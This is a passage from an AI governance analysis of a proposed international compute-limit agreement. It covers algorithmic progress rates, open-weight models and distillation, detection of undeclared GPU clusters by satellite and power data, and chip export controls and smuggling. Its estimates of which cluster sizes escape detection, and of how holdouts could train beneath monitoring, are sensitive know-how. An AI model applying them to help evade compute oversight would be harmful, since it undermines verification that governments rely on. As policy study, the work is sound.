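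A small-scale experiment points the same way. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined each year's published training methods with each year's public data, from 2019 to 2025, in runs of up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 1.9-fold a year. Even the largest runs used 100,000 times less compute than the Strict Threshold, so they are weak evidence about a cluster of 1,000 chips. But they suggest that much of the gain is already in public data collections, which a holdout can download.

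The choice of rate matters a great deal over three years. The table shows how long 1,000 chips would need to match a run that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today:

| Yearly fall in computation needed | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (halving every 14 months) | 9 years | 2.7 years |
| 3-fold | 5.3 years | 7 months |
| 3.5-fold | 4.5 years | 4.4 months |
| 5.3-fold (halving every 5 months) | 3 years | 39 days |
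| 16-fold (low catch-up estimate) | 1 year | 34 hours |
| 60-fold (high catch-up estimate) | 3 months | under 1 hour |

The catch-up figures for three years should not be taken literally, because a follower that has caught up has nothing left to copy and must make its own discoveries.

### What the loss data of 2026 add

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The evaluation group METR then analysed the figures, which cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

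Loss falls when a developer uses more chips, finds better methods or collects better data, and a curve of loss over time can't separate these causes. The curve therefore doesn't show that the computation needed for a given ability now falls seven times as fast. Calculating g also requires knowing how much computation each model took.

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a less dramatic explanation that fits the dates. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and used chips it had accumulated in the meantime. Outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months each, so one run, or two that partly overlapped, would fit within the period of the steep fall. If gw is right, much of the jump was a one-time gain. gw presents this as the hypothesis that other explanations must improve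 on, and doesn't claim to have proved it.

The measurements may also be unreliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested its models on a small amount of text, and that a change in how newer models divide text into pieces may have distorted the comparison. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on the published curve, though they are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training.

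Loss doesn't capture those stages. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss is independent of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback on the results. The omission can be large. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

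Threefold a year is therefore still a reasonable figure for planning, but members should be prepared for faster progress. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which cut the computation needed 7.2-fold in a single step. AI may also speed up the research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) concludes from METR's review of Anthropic that AI already accelerates AI research much more than Davidson had expected. If an agreement halted AI research among its members, this acceleration would continue only in holdouts with strong models of their own.

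### Open-weight models as a starting point

The times above assume that a holdout trains its model from scratch. It would probably begin with an open-weight model, whose trained weights anyone can download. An agreement can't recall copies already downloaded. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for example, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, five times the Strict Threshold. Repeating that run would take two months on 1,000 chips, 19 months on 100 and ten years on 16, so downloading the model saves the smallest clusters the most time.

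The holdout could then train the model further. The MIRI draft caps such training at 10^23 FLOP to prevent large changes to published models, but the cap wouldn't bind a holdout. A holdout could reach 10^23 FLOP in 28 hours with 1,000 chips, in 12 days with 100, or in about ten weeks with 16, which is so few that even a member wouldn't have to register them.

It is hard to predict how much ability this would add. The difference between GPT-4o and o3 shows that reinforcement learning can add a lot without better pretraining, but OpenAI had skilled staff and its own methods. A holdout with few experienced researchers would probably get less from the same computation.

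Holdouts can also learn from models that they can't download. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that a lack of computing power holds Chinese companies back, but that they stay close to the frontier by distilling American models on a large scale and using loopholes in export controls. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in that explanation. If the explanation is right, an agreement that cuts off non-parties' chips but lets them use members' models would leave them an important way to keep up. The commentary to the MIRI draft mentions a ban on such use as a possible further step.

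A state outside the agreement can use open-weight models to start close to the published frontier, but no further. If members stopped releasing new ones, the level it could start from would stop rising. Each year of delay before an agreement raises that level.

### Whether partial membership is enough

In its November 2025 reply to critics, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an agreement can work without every country. A coalition that includes the United States, China and their close allies would control the advanced chips, the factories that make them, and most cloud computing. Countries outside the coalition could not buy or build enough chips for frontier training, and could not rent them without being noticed. Rules against assisting banned research would also apply to members' citizens and companies abroad. If a country outside the coalition still came close to building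 ASI, members would detect the project and disrupt it.

The reply also presents the opposing case. If a project anywhere reached ASI, everyone else's restraint would be useless. Partial membership slows the cautious states while the reckless ones continue. Members that see a holdout pulling ahead, and doubt that anyone can stop it, may leave and join the race with their own chips. Researchers may move to countries without limits. Companies there can undercut competitors that pay for compliance, which gives firms everywhere a reason to lobby against joining. A member could even send forbidden research to a non-party in secret.

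The premise about chips is strong for new supply. Chip design, manufacturing and lithography are all bottlenecks, and nearly all the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need comes from two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and an American one, Micron. A coalition that included the United States, China and their allies could close almost every route to new chips. Without China, the premise is much weaker, because China makes its own AI chips.

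Cutting off the supply of new chips makes the largest runs difficult but does little to protect a low limit. An estimated 2.1 million existing chips would be outside even the broadest agreement, enough for 2,100 clusters of 1,000 chips. Each cluster could reach the Strict Threshold in 12 days.

Control over cloud computing is plausible where the machines are in member states. The MIRI draft lets non-parties keep renting those machines under the same monitoring as everyone else. Control is less plausible for data centres that members' companies own abroad, because the host government can keep inspectors out.

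MIRI's case is weakest on researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, so even a few who moved could make a difference. They propose paying former AI developers to do safer research and threatening to arrest those who continue banned work abroad. Neither measure affects a non-member country's own citizens. This is a minor gap if the country has hardly any AI researchers, but a serious one in the case of China, whose laboratories have world-class talent, according to Anthropic.

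Companies would find it harder to move than researchers would. Under the MIRI draft's transfer and export rules, a developer that left a member state could not take its chips. It would arrive with its knowledge and perhaps a copy of its models, and would have to find computing power in a country that could no longer import chips.

The MIRI team also expects that a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage. By the formula, methods must improve 100-fold before 1,000 chips are as useful as 100,000 are today, which takes about four years if methods improve threefold a year. A holdout working alone would probably need longer, since testing new methods also takes chips. In the model from *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. If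 members kept publishing their research, however, the holdout would benefit from experiments it had too few chips to run itself.

The objection that one project is enough assumes that the project can build ASI. Runs of 5 × 10^26 FLOP with the methods of 2025 did not produce ASI, so a holdout using the same methods would need more compute than that, which would take 1,000 chips over 16 years. The objection is already strong for a holdout with 100,000 chips, and it becomes stronger for smaller holdouts every year that training methods improve.

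Whether members would lose their restraint is the hardest point to test, because it concerns how governments behave under threat. Their response would depend largely on what they knew about clusters outside the agreement. A government confident that the largest of these had 5,000 chips could calculate that a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about three years with current methods, so it could wait for more information. Without any idea of the cluster's size, it would have to prepare for the worst. Even a complete registry of members' clusters cannot provide that confidence, which requires intelligence about the states outside the agreement.

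Partial membership could thus support a limit near today's frontier for some years, as long as China is a member, but it could not reliably keep every state outside the agreement below 10^24 FLOP.

### Preventing every breach or slowing a race

MIRI wants a halt that nobody breaks and that could last for decades. Other proposals aim to slow development so that safety research can catch up. A slowdown can work even if some countries exceed the limit, as long as countries outside the agreement don't overtake the members before that research has caught up. If one comes close, the members can end the slowdown and start training larger models again.

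How long a slowdown could last depends on the largest outside cluster. Suppose members limit training runs to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A holdout with 100,000 chips could match them in 58 days. One with 1,000 chips would need 16 years if its methods didn't improve. If methods improve threefold a year, it could match them in three and a half years by waiting about two years and seven months and then training for eleven months. A holdout with 5,000 chips could do it in about two years. Even under this pessimistic assumption about the holdout's access to better methods, a two-year slowdown could therefore work with outside clusters of up to about 5,000 H100-equivalents, but a permanent ban at the same level could not, because even the smaller clusters would eventually catch up.

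Several recent proposals have this more limited aim. Pachocki suggests that AI companies adopt common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and agree not to pass each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. According to Lorica's summary of Anthropic's concerns, companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning and could use the wait to find better training methods. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a loss limit worthwhile but not as good as other ways of slowing development. They also warn that developers could game it. For example, a model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable and still score poorly at predicting ordinary text.

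Limits on a model's loss would be especially hard to apply to holdouts. If members know how many chips a holdout has, they can calculate the largest training run it could have completed in a given time, but they would have to obtain the resulting model and test it to learn its loss. FLOP is a cruder measure of ability than loss, but members can estimate it from a distance.

A slowdown also needs fewer members. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes one between the United States and China, with inspectors working alongside staff in AI companies and data centres. These inspections would miss clusters in third countries, which is acceptable while those clusters remain small. *America First* considers whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model.

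An American slowdown without China would depend entirely on the size of the American lead, which Scher and colleagues put at about six months. A shortage of computing power alone would not keep China from reaching a fixed limit for long. With only a tenth of its estimated 3.5 million H100-equivalents in one cluster, China could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under three weeks.

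## Finding large clusters in states that declare nothing

The parties to an agreement would have to find out for themselves how many chips a state outside it has in one place. They could probably find a cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner had built it openly, but they could not count on finding one of 1,000. Even after finding a site, they often could not tell from outside whether it was training a new model or running an existing one.

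### What the parties can do without the host's consent

The MIRI draft would give inspectors in member states the register, advance notice of chip transfers, permanent access to declared sites, and challenge inspections, which are visits to suspicious undeclared sites. A non-party has agreed to none of these measures. Proposals that depend on access to AI companies would be even less effective there. AI Frontiers would have auditors use the records that companies already keep of employees' screens, keystrokes and computing jobs, but a non-party can refuse to admit the auditors.

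Member governments would still have human sources and their national technical means (satellites, signals intelligence and other remote sensing). They would also have chip sellers' records. If the United States were a member, its chip companies could give investigators a list of most buyers outside China.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how useful such a list would be to them. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributes 1.1 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. That would limit the largest hidden cluster to about a million chips, which is still very large, since a million H100s in one place could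 finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in six days. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, and smuggled chips drop out of the sales records.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests monitoring purchases of the equipment, besides chips, used to build and run data centres. Customs records can show where key components go.

Large projects also involve many people, any of whom might reveal the project. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) counted 287 contributors named in the paper on GPT-4, 529 in the one on Llama 3 and 1,254 in the one on Gemini. These lists probably leave out the workers who built and maintained the data centres. However, a government could limit a secret project to a small, vetted group, and the number of people needed will probably fall as AI does more of the engineering.

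Whistleblowers in a non-member state would be in a weaker position because they would have to approach a foreign government alone. In a member state, inspectors could meet employees regularly and the government could offer them legal protection.

The nuclear record suggests that national intelligence services would make most of the discoveries. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from these services instead of finding the evidence itself. Members with weak services would have to rely on the findings of stronger ones.

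### How detection weakens with size

Scher and colleagues judged which clusters intelligence services could find, and the table below lists their judgements by cluster size. They do not report testing these judgements.

They also had member states in mind. Their timetable has authorities monitoring every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. To do this, governments would use mandatory reporting, sales records and their own police. In a country that hasn't joined, nobody with police powers would be looking for clusters. This matters a lot for small clusters. The draft rates satellites and power monitoring as very useful at 10,000 H100-equivalents but of no value at 100, where it relies on inspections, supply-chain tracking, black-market monitoring and whistleblowers.

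Koopmanschap and Barten reach similar size limits by asking what a camera could see. Chips turn electricity into heat, and removing large amounts of heat requires large outdoor cooling equipment.

| H100-equivalents | Judgement of Scher and colleagues | Visible signs | Ordinary sites that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Hard to hide | Large site with heavy power lines and a substation | Aluminium smelters, desalination plants |
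| 10,000 | Probably findable | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building | Few |
| 1,000 | Unclear | Air-cooled chillers on the roof or the ground | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | Difficult | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the cluster fits in a 12-metre container | A large share of commercial buildings |

A building of about 2,000 square metres can hold 10,000 H100-equivalents. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so a small building with a row of towers stands out.

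Koopmanschap and Barten cite only one practical test, a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. It identified every data centre above 10 megawatts (MW) in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Four sites are very few, and since none fell between 3.2 and 10 MW, the classifier's real limit could be anywhere in that range. They acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

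Smaller sites are also much more numerous. A 2023 estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, which is enough power for about 100 H100s. Analysts could examine 1,325 sites one by one, but at 0.1 MW they would also have to rule out millions of ordinary businesses with similar power use.

Other sensors help in narrower ways. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as promising because the heat from chips is hard to mask, but a small cluster gives off no more heat than many ordinary businesses. Drones and aircraft get a closer view than satellites, though the host can close its airspace to them. Seismic and acoustic sensors must be near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country.

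All these estimates assume the owner isn't trying to hide the site. If the owner is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest would be hard to hide. This weakens the case for a high training limit as well as for a low one. A hidden cluster of 50,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under four months, too soon for members that need six months to react.

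The search would be easier if exporters stopped all new deliveries, because investigators would need to find only the chips that were already in the country when the agreement began.

### The power draw of a 10,000-chip site

An H100 uses about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them use 7 MW, not counting the rest of their servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the specifications of complete servers to estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, which implies 13 MW for 10,000. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates the size of data centres from a distance, adds 14 percent for other computing equipment, then 20 to 40 percent for cooling and other overheads at peak load.

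| What the figure includes | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | 10,000 × 0.7 kW | 7 MW |
| Complete servers | 10,000 × 1.3 kW | 13 MW |
| All computing equipment | 13 MW × 1.14 | 15 MW |
| Whole site at peak | 15 MW × 1.2 to 1.4 | 18–21 MW |

A site with about 10,000 H100s would draw about 20 MW, twice what Koopmanschap and Barten assume. If they are right that analysts can find sites that draw at least 10 MW, analysts could find a site with only about 5,000 H100s.

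Newer chips make detection harder because they do more work with the same electricity. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, an entry on a data centre in Nebraska, estimates that the site has 199,000 H100-equivalents today and uses 237 MW for its computing equipment. By the third quarter of 2028, it should have 904,000 on 395 MW. The power needed per H100-equivalent would fall from 1.2 kW to 0.44 kW, so 10,000 H100-equivalents would need 4.4 MW before cooling. A holdout that could no longer import chips would not benefit from these efficiency gains.

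A 20 MW load is modest by industrial standards. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. Some reach 500 MW. Paper mills, chemical plants and large hospital or university campuses also use a lot of power. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, which distinguishes it from most offices but not from a cryptocurrency mine or a factory that runs continuously.

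Power data can give the parties a list of sites that might hold large clusters. In a member state, inspectors could visit them, and Scher and colleagues suggest checking every aluminium smelter in case someone has secretly converted one into a data centre. In a non-party, analysts would have to compare the list with satellite images. They might not get a list at all, since utilities hold the detailed records and have no reason to share them.

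### What Epoch AI's tracking shows

Epoch AI's tracking of data centres is the best public evidence of what outsiders can find with commercial satellite images. The project started with 13 of the largest sites in the United States and now covers other countries too. Its staff usually learn of a site from company announcements, news reports or social media, then look for it in the images. They look for cooling equipment outside the building, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

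Cooling equipment also indicates a cluster's size. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, then estimates how much heat they can remove using a model based on hundreds of commercial products. For one Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of computing power draw to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

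That is accurate enough to be useful for an agreement. If members believed a cluster had 10,000 H100-equivalents and the true number was 1.4 times higher or lower, a training run they expected to take 19 months would take between 14 and 27 months. In practice the uncertainty would be larger, because analysts must also know which chips are inside. Epoch AI often infers this from its records of what each company has bought, and such records would be poor for a holdout that used smuggled chips.

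Some errors have been much bigger. The model's first estimate for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of its size, because staff had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. The method also works badly for Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space.

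On 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. This isn't a detection rate, and a government searching for hidden clusters could find a larger or smaller share. Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and mostly leaves out those that opened before 2024, so a government searching one country with better satellites should find more. But Epoch AI also relies heavily on information that a secretive state wouldn't publish. For example, its staff read a news report that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, searched images of the county, and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Without the report, they would have had no reason to search there.

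Coverage is also weakest at the sizes that matter most for an agreement. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many data centres below 100 MW, which is enough power for about 50,000 H100s by the calculation above.

Smaller member states would find it hard to check such findings themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its general method but doesn't explain in detail how to interpret the images. Another tracker, SemiAnalysis, sells its model to companies and doesn't make it public.

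### Locating a cluster and knowing its use

The naval treaties of the early twentieth century needed no inspectors, because no state could hide a fleet under construction. The largest AI data centres are similarly visible, but unlike battleships they have many ordinary uses. A company may use the same building to experiment on models, train them and run them for customers. Epoch AI can estimate the capacity of Google's Omaha site from a distance, but it labels its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative". Learning what a government project abroad is computing will be harder than identifying the user of a commercial data centre in Nebraska.

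Network traffic reveals little because the huge amounts of data that chips exchange during training stay inside the site. Power use is somewhat more informative. Baker and colleagues think power measurements may distinguish training from running a model, but are too coarse to check a rule against particular kinds of training. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are more doubtful. They observe that it would be very difficult to classify the work reliably, even with substantial data on how the hardware is used and an owner who hides nothing.

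The distinction between training a model and running one is also becoming less clear. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* explains that a large part of reinforcement learning consists of running the model. Even if an observer correctly concluded that a cluster was mostly running a model, the cluster could still be training one.

The two verification reports reach many of the same conclusions about what is possible without the host's consent, but they share an author, Miles Brundage, so they are not fully independent. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check large-scale AI work: security features built into chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The chip features, recording devices and sensors all require the owner's cooperation, and in practice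 so do interviews. Against a holdout, only national intelligence would remain fully available, though a weaker form of whistleblowing would also be possible. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open sources as supplements because a determined owner can get around them.

Harack and colleagues find that methods that don't need a country's consent can show broadly how it is investing in chips and power, but are "of limited use" for learning what the chips compute. Spying and cyber operations can uncover important facts but are unlikely to provide continuous, reliable knowledge of everything that runs in a rival's data centres. The researchers conclude that methods used without consent cannot verify compliance with AI rules on their own.

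The reports differ mainly on how much intelligence services can contribute. Baker and colleagues argue that each of their six methods, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, though they say it is unclear how effective intelligence would be. A well-placed source inside a project could reveal what satellites can't, but members can't count on having one in every holdout, and hearing nothing from sources in a country would prove little. Harack and colleagues' more cautious view is therefore the better basis for an agreement.

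Members might eventually detect a new model from its economic, scientific or military effects, but perhaps only after it had caused harm. A state that used the model only for its own research would produce even fewer signs.

Members would therefore often have to act on what a cluster could do. They could assume that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 19 months, counting from the day they found it. They would accuse many ordinary cloud companies if they assumed that every such site was training a forbidden model, but they could lose most of their time to respond if they waited for proof. Baker and colleagues suggest diplomacy and pressure for non-member states that host large clusters, along with export controls and energy policies that keep AI hardware concentrated in cooperative countries.

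## Denying chips and chipmaking equipment to non-parties

Governments can control their own companies' sales more easily than they can detect clusters abroad. If the United States, China and the other countries in the chip supply chain all refused to supply non-parties, none of them could buy enough new chips for a cluster of hundreds of thousands. A refusal would do much less to prevent clusters of one or two thousand chips, which smugglers can supply. It also wouldn't affect the chips that non-parties already own, or stop them from renting members' computers over a network.

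### What Article VI allows and forbids

Article VI of the MIRI draft covers the production and sale of chips. The Coalition Technical Body would follow every new AI chip from the factory, through testing, packaging and assembly, until its owner installed it in a declared cluster. A factory that the body couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues set different rules for different goods and buyers:

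| Goods | Sale within or between parties | Sale to a non-party |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval; the technical body tracks them | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | No presumption; the United States and China must both agree | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips, and equipment for making them | Unrestricted | Only if the technical body authorises and tracks the sale |

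Article VI lists no grounds for an exception to the presumption of denial. The United States and China, which can each veto the technical body's decisions, would have to settle cases such as that of a hospital in a non-party state that wanted a small cluster to read scans.

The denial rule also covers "entities outside a Party State", which on a plain reading includes the foreign branches of members' companies. An American cloud company could not send new chips to its data centre in the United Arab Emirates while the Emirates stayed out of the agreement. Its cluster there would stop growing, so the Emirati government would have fewer chips to seize.

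The Executive Council may also cap the number of AI chips made each year, leaving enough to replace old ones and expand modestly. Scher and colleagues propose this to keep parties from stockpiling chips before they withdraw. The cap would also make it harder for non-parties to get chips, because smugglers would have fewer to divert.

Equipment gets stricter treatment because its effects last longer. Owners typically use an AI chip for a few years, but a factory can make chips for many years. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds a chip industry with other members' machines and then leaves. Suppose one member imports 50,000 chips a year for three years and another makes 50,000 a year in its own factory. If both then withdraw, each has 150,000 chips. Five years later, the importer has at most 150,000, while the manufacturer could have 400,000.

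Western governments had a similar problem in the Cold War, when they coordinated controls on exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. In the early 1980s, a Toshiba subsidiary evaded those controls and sold the Soviet Union milling machines for submarine propellers, and Western governments had no way to take back the propellers the Soviets made with them.

The draft requires American and Chinese agreement even for equipment sales within one country. China could block an American toolmaker's sale to a factory in Arizona, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese toolmaker selling to a factory in Shanghai. Washington could also use its veto to keep ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China, as it has done by pressuring the Dutch government. China would have to accept a lasting American veto over its chip industry in exchange for a veto over America's,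 which may be among the hardest terms to negotiate.

Many machines can make both AI chips and phone chips, and Article VI does not restrict trade between parties in equipment for non-AI chips. A member could buy a lithography machine for a phone-chip factory and later use it to make AI chips. Scher and colleagues leave the full list of restricted equipment to an annex, which would have to deal with machines that have both uses.

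### Phones, cars and the 28-nanometre line

The rule on other advanced chips affects far more trade than the rule on AI chips. The MIRI draft defines an advanced chip as one made with a 28-nanometre process or better. The figure names a generation of manufacturing technology, and newer generations have smaller numbers. Chipmakers began mass production at 28 nanometres around 2011. Nearly every smartphone on sale today has a processor from a newer generation, as do the touchscreens and driver-assistance systems of modern cars, though many of a car's simpler chips are made with older processes.

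Article VI doesn't settle whether selling a phone counts as selling the chip inside it. If it does, the technical body would have to authorise and track every shipment of phones, laptops and cars to a non-party, and people worldwide buy more than a billion smartphones a year. If it doesn't, a non-party could import finished phones, but its phone factories could not freely import processors. That restriction would mainly benefit factories in member states.

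The technical body could make the rule workable by issuing general licences that approve phone and car chips as whole classes, and examining only chips that resemble AI chips. Scher and colleagues point out that today's AI chips are easy to recognise by their large high-bandwidth memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But slow licensing would quickly hurt a non-party with a car industry. In the 2021 chip shortage, carmakers halted production because they lacked cheap chips.

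For a training limit, the rule's restrictions on equipment matter more than those on chips. A country with a 28-nanometre factory can make AI chips, though poor ones. Google used a 28-nanometre process for its first AI chip, the TPU of 2015, which performed 92 trillion 8-bit operations a second. It would take more than 20 of these TPUs to match the arithmetic speed of one H100, and they could only run models, not train them. To train models on 28-nanometre chips, a non-party would need a better design and a lot of electricity, but not the newest lithography machines.

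### Supply tied to safeguards

A state gets chips under the MIRI draft by joining, whereas Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would require an International AI Agency to certify the state's AI rules. Besides the chip registry and audits, exporters would keep custody records and later build security features into the chips. The last phase would extend the agreement to reinforce the agency's safeguards.

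Nuclear suppliers have tried two ways of restricting exports to states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The NPT forbids its parties to supply nuclear material to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover that material. For many years, a supplier could therefore sell a reactor to a non-party even if the buyer let inspectors monitor nothing else. In 1992, the Nuclear Suppliers Group began to require safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear activities. It made an exception in 2008 for India, which had never joined the treaty.

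An AI agreement could copy the older nuclear rule and supply a single data centre in a non-party state under permanent inspection. Members could monitor that site, but the host could move its ordinary computing work there and use its unmonitored chips for training. The stricter 1992 rule would avoid this problem by requiring the buyer to open all its large clusters to inspection before it received any chips. A government that accepted this would have taken on much of what membership requires.

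Either scheme would be safer if exporters could disable chips after delivery. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop features that could withstand secret tampering by a government. In 2025 they knew of no significant progress since the estimate was made. Until such features exist, an exporter that loses confidence in a customer can only stop sending chips.

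### The supply chain on which denial depends

A refusal to sell works only if the buyer has no other supplier. Few companies can provide what is needed to make an advanced AI chip, and they are in different countries:

| Step | Main suppliers | Location | Effect of a refusal on a holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and sale of chips | NVIDIA | United States | Deliveries of finished chips stop at once |
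| Manufacture of advanced processors | TSMC | Taiwan | The holdout cannot order chips of its own design |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | The holdout can make few chips once its stock of memory runs out |
| Lithography machines for the most advanced chips | ASML | Netherlands | The holdout cannot equip new factories, but existing ones keep working |

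Manufacturing is even more concentrated than TSMC's market share suggests. When Scher and colleagues wrote, most AI chips came from versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants could run. Inspectors at a few plants could therefore count nearly all new AI chips.

The United States can do a good deal to deny chips to non-parties without the help of other governments. TSMC's factories depend on American machines and software, which lets Washington apply its export rules to chips made in Taiwan. But companies that expect the rules to last have a strong incentive to replace American parts in their products. A treaty that Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands helped write would last longer than one that depended on American pressure.

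The case for these controls assumes that a holdout needs many advanced chips in one place. Belfield acknowledges that it would weaken if better algorithms or training across distant sites made such large clusters unnecessary.

### If China stays outside

Under a sales ban, the growth of China's stock would depend on its own chipmakers, and public figures on their output are rough. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026. If the world's stock grew 2.6-fold to 35 million H100-equivalents in the year to December 2026, it increased by about 21.5 million. Even if NVIDIA made all of that increase, Huawei's output would be under 900,000 H100-equivalents. Other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, would add to the national total.

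At that rate, Huawei could enlarge China's estimated stock of 3.5 million H100-equivalents by at most a quarter in a year. Under an import ban, China's stock would grow far more slowly than the rest of the world's, if the rest of the world kept building. The ban would do little to enforce a fixed limit, because 900,000 H100-equivalents in one cluster could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in less than a week.

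The ban on equipment would matter more against China than the ban on chips. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early 2025 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, put Huawei at least one to two generations behind NVIDIA in both performance and manufacturing. Chinese factories could keep using the foreign machines they already had, but those machines need spare parts and visiting engineers. The MIRI draft's definition of equipment mentions neither, so the annex should add both.

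China could also supply other holdouts. If Huawei made 860,000 H100-equivalents a year and exported 5 percent to one country, that country would have 43,000, enough to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in under five months. China is short of chips, which gives it a reason to keep them at home, but it might still sell some to a close partner or to a government whose support it wanted.

If China joined the agreement, inspectors would track its chips from the factory, like other members' chips, and the remaining non-parties would have no one to buy large quantities from. This is probably the largest benefit of Chinese membership for denying chips to non-parties.

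### American export controls since 2022

The best evidence on denial comes from the controls that the United States has applied to China since October 2022. The first controls blocked sales of the fastest AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. NVIDIA then designed the H800 for Chinese customers. It had slower links to other chips than the H100, which kept it within the rules, but it did the arithmetic for AI training just as fast.

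The US government banned the H800 a year later, after Chinese companies had bought many of them. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 of these chips to train DeepSeek-V3, a run three times the size of the MIRI draft's Strict Threshold. Article VI avoids this mistake by denying non-parties all specialised AI chips, whatever their speed. Negotiators would still have to define an AI chip precisely, and a company could try to design around the definition.

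Chinese buyers also used smugglers. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. That range equals roughly 2 to 12 percent of the world's AI computing power at that time. It is wide because smugglers leave few records, and the existing records account for only part of the total. For example, Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments differ by $3.2 billion, enough to buy a little over 100,000 H100s at about $30,000 each, or a sixth of the median estimate.

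The median estimate implies a leak of about 5 percent, which is small enough for a policy that aims to keep a rival's industry behind but too large for a low training limit. A cluster of 1,000 chips, enough to reach the Strict Threshold in 12 days, is 0.15 percent of the median estimate and would cost about $25 million at the price CSIS uses. With a higher limit of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, members that needed six months to stop a run could tolerate a cluster of up to 32,000 chips, about 5 percent of the number smugglers are thought to have brought into China.

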